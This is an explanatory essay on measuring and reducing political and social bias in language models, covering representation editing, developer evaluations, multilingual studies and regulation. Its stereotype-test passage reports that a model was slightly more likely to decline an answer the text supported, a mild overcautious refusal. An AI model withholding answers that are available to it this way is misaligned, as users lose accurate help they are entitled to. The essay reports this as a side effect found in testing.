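*Edited representation:* h′ = h − (h·v)·v

Here h is the original representation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose two CVs differ only in the applicant's gender, and the model represents them as (3, 4) and (−3, 4). If the first number encodes gender, v is (1, 0) and both CVs become (0, 4), so the model can no longer distinguish them. Real representations have thousands of numbers, and gender can affect many of them, so INLP trains a new classifier and repeats the process.

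Trhlik and colleagues applied this to BERT and two small models. Removing gender lowered overall bias in all three, but removing race did not, and it made the models less accurate. They also cite research in which more complex classifiers could still detect the attribute after editing, so the editing had hidden some of the bias from the simple test. Karvonen and Marks, however, narrowed a racial gap in realistic hiring tests by suppressing the model's representation of race.

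Such editing avoids the expense of retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a commercial model usually lacks. Somebody also has to name the attribute in advance, and nobody would have looked for a preference for existing policies before Wynes and colleagues found one. Some uses need the attribute, because an AI assistant for doctors that could not distinguish men from women would give bad advice about prostate cancer.

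### Answers that show more than one view

A developer can change what a model presents without changing its leanings. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to represent several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. Users seem to like this approach. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. In the same study, prompting made many of the models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But trust is a poor measure of success, because people may also trust an answer that treats a weak argument as equal to a strong one.

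Matching a model's answers to the spread of public opinion is difficult. If the model gave each view as often as people hold it, its answers would match opinion across all users, but each user would see only one side. It could instead describe the split in every answer, which is more informative but makes answers longer and doesn't tell the user which side has better evidence. The developer would also have to choose which population's opinion to match, since opinion may be split quite differently in the United States and Turkey.

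### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics and words a question on each in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader, the model GPT-5 thinking, scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

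- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged liberal questions produced the most. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because even the reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

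OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including those about code and recipes, showed signs of political bias. If political and social subjects came up as often as in Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations (5.75%), the upper limit would be about 0.17% of answers on those subjects. This is still low, but the grader judges each answer separately, so it is much better at catching an openly one-sided answer than a slight lean that appears only in a comparison of hundreds of matched answers.

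Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
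|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own, which asks for even-handedness |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own, which asks for even-handedness |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 is not quite fair, because only Claude had instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic says that differences in set-up may have affected the results. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, much less often than they treated both sides alike.

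The test mostly measures whether a model helps both sides equally when asked. A model could write equally good essays for and against a strike and still favour the strikers when someone asks what happened. This may be one reason GPT-5 scored 89% on this test, while the OpenAI model in the *Washington Post*'s test was nearly always one-sided.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them, so the 92% figure is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

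Anthropic has kept using the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the underlying model scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Even-handedness scores this close to 100% leave little room to detect further improvement.

The same document reports a test of social stereotypes in which only some questions include enough information to answer. Mythos 5.1 correctly declined to guess on all the questions without enough information. But when the text did identify the right person and that answer fit a stereotype, the model was slightly more likely to say it couldn't tell. Its score was −0.91%, where zero means no lean. This shows how training against one bias can produce a mild error in the other direction.

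### What a developer's own test can miss

Unlike outsiders, a developer can test a model before release, compare it with earlier versions and examine real conversations. But it also chooses what counts as bias, and it may train the model towards the same standard. Anthropic trains Claude to have traits that favour balance, and its test rewards balance too. A high score therefore shows that Claude does what Anthropic intended, but Claude could still have slants that Anthropic never considered.

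Both companies concentrated on American politics, and OpenAI excluded web search. Language also matters a great deal. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A simple program learned to distinguish the passages for and against the position, then measured where the neutral ones fell between them.

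The answers varied far more with the language of the request than with the model. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. But systematic variation was only 12% of all variation, and most of the rest came from differences in how the requests were worded. All the models also received the same translations, so some of the language effect may come from the translators' choice of words.

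These results make the bias difficult to correct. The effect of a language changed from topic to topic, so a developer could not apply one adjustment to all answers in Greek, for example. Users would not escape the effect by switching chatbots either, because the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern fairly well (a correlation of 0.61).

Amayuelas and colleagues also applied a grading procedure like Anthropic's to 12,318 pairs of passages. The judge, a Google model, rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. With judges from three developers, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, a wider gap than the one between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's results. A single percentage therefore means little without the name of the judge. The judges agreed on the lowest-scoring topics, which were gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction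 in all 11 models.

Outside tests can also cover subjects a company overlooked. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of legally equivalent conflicts between different countries. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. A test based on American party politics would have missed this.

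### What users can do

Labels and general warnings are easy to add, but they have mostly failed to reduce an AI's influence, including in the autocomplete experiments. Links to sources help only people who open them, and the sources can be partisan too. Settings that let users change a chatbot's style do not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* states that these settings leave the facts unchanged, but they can still change which facts an answer emphasizes.

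Training in critical use might work better if it taught people how to respond to bias as well as warning them about it. For example, they could make a habit of reversing their questions, by asking about repealing a policy as well as introducing it, or by swapping the two countries in a dispute. This takes a minute and can expose a large bias, such as the preference for existing policies, but not a slight one.

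### What the law requires

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. An amendment in July postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an older, unmodified screening tool for years without meeting the rules.

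The amendment also makes testing easier. To compare how a tool treats different ethnic groups, a company needs to know people's ethnicity, which European privacy law strictly protects. The amendment lets more companies process such data to detect and correct bias, as long as this is strictly necessary and they have considered using less sensitive data first. It does not require them to look for bias.

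Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU legislation may not be enough to deal with AI that shapes opinion by rewriting or explaining people's posts. A writing assistant doesn't decide who gets a job or a loan, and each edit may be trivial, so rules aimed at harmful decisions are poorly suited to it. A summary of training data would not reveal slanted editing either, and in Grok's case the main cause was an instruction added after training.

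In the United States, President Trump's order of July 2025 covers only language models that the federal government buys. It sets out two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, models must be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model with a slant that nobody chose might comply with the ban on intentional encoding, but it is unclear whether it would meet the general requirement of neutrality.

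The White House budget director told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report biased answers, though these reports will catch blatant bias better than passive bias. An agency may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, including those with paired prompts. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

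According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the guidance does not ban any particular model and only requires information about how a model works. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, later drafted a stricter contract clause. It would make contractors ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" according to the principles, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains. *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from the contractors' group CGP, objects that most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model and cannot guarantee its neutrality.

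State law can apply to private employers. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois House Bill 3773 has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. It also forbids using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics such as race, and requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The law covers passive bias more directly than the federal order does. But an applicant who knows AI was involved still sees only their own rejection, and the law does not require employers to test their tools.

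### Whether neutrality is a workable target

Four civil-liberties and technology groups asked the GSA in August 2026 to drop the neutrality requirement. EPIC (2026), one of the four, calls the requirement technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. The draft would let the government judge compliance with its own benchmarks. It does not define terms such as "objectivity", so officials could choose a benchmark that suited the current administration. A company that failed could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

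The objection that neutrality is infeasible is correct if neutrality means having no slant by any standard. The four baselines conflict, and *Clash of Languages* found that a model's neutral position changes with the wording of the request. But narrower targets are feasible. For example, people can measure whether a model gives a Republican and a Democrat equally thorough help, and Mythos 5.1 improved on this measure. The objection about political misuse is harder to answer, since someone also has to choose a narrow target.

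Companies already make this choice, if less visibly. OpenAI penalises one-sided answers only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic asks for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking, so somebody has to decide which disputes qualify. A balanced answer about how minimum wages affect jobs is the goal if the developer considers the question open, but an error if it considers the evidence settled. The federal order contains the same tension, because truth-seeking and neutrality conflict whenever the evidence favours one party's position.

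A developer who trains a model to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones, as Anthropic does, makes a deliberate political choice, so critics would be partly right to say that every correction merely replaces passive bias with deliberate slant. But leaving a known slant in place is also a choice, and outsiders can examine a deliberate correction if the developer publishes it. For example, outsiders could find the source of Grok's slant on abortion because X publishes Grok's instructions.

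Publication makes the choice of baseline easier to contest, though it does not settle who should choose. A developer could report results for several baselines, using judges from different companies and testing in the languages its users speak. Readers who disagree about what neutrality means could then see how far the model falls short of their own standard.
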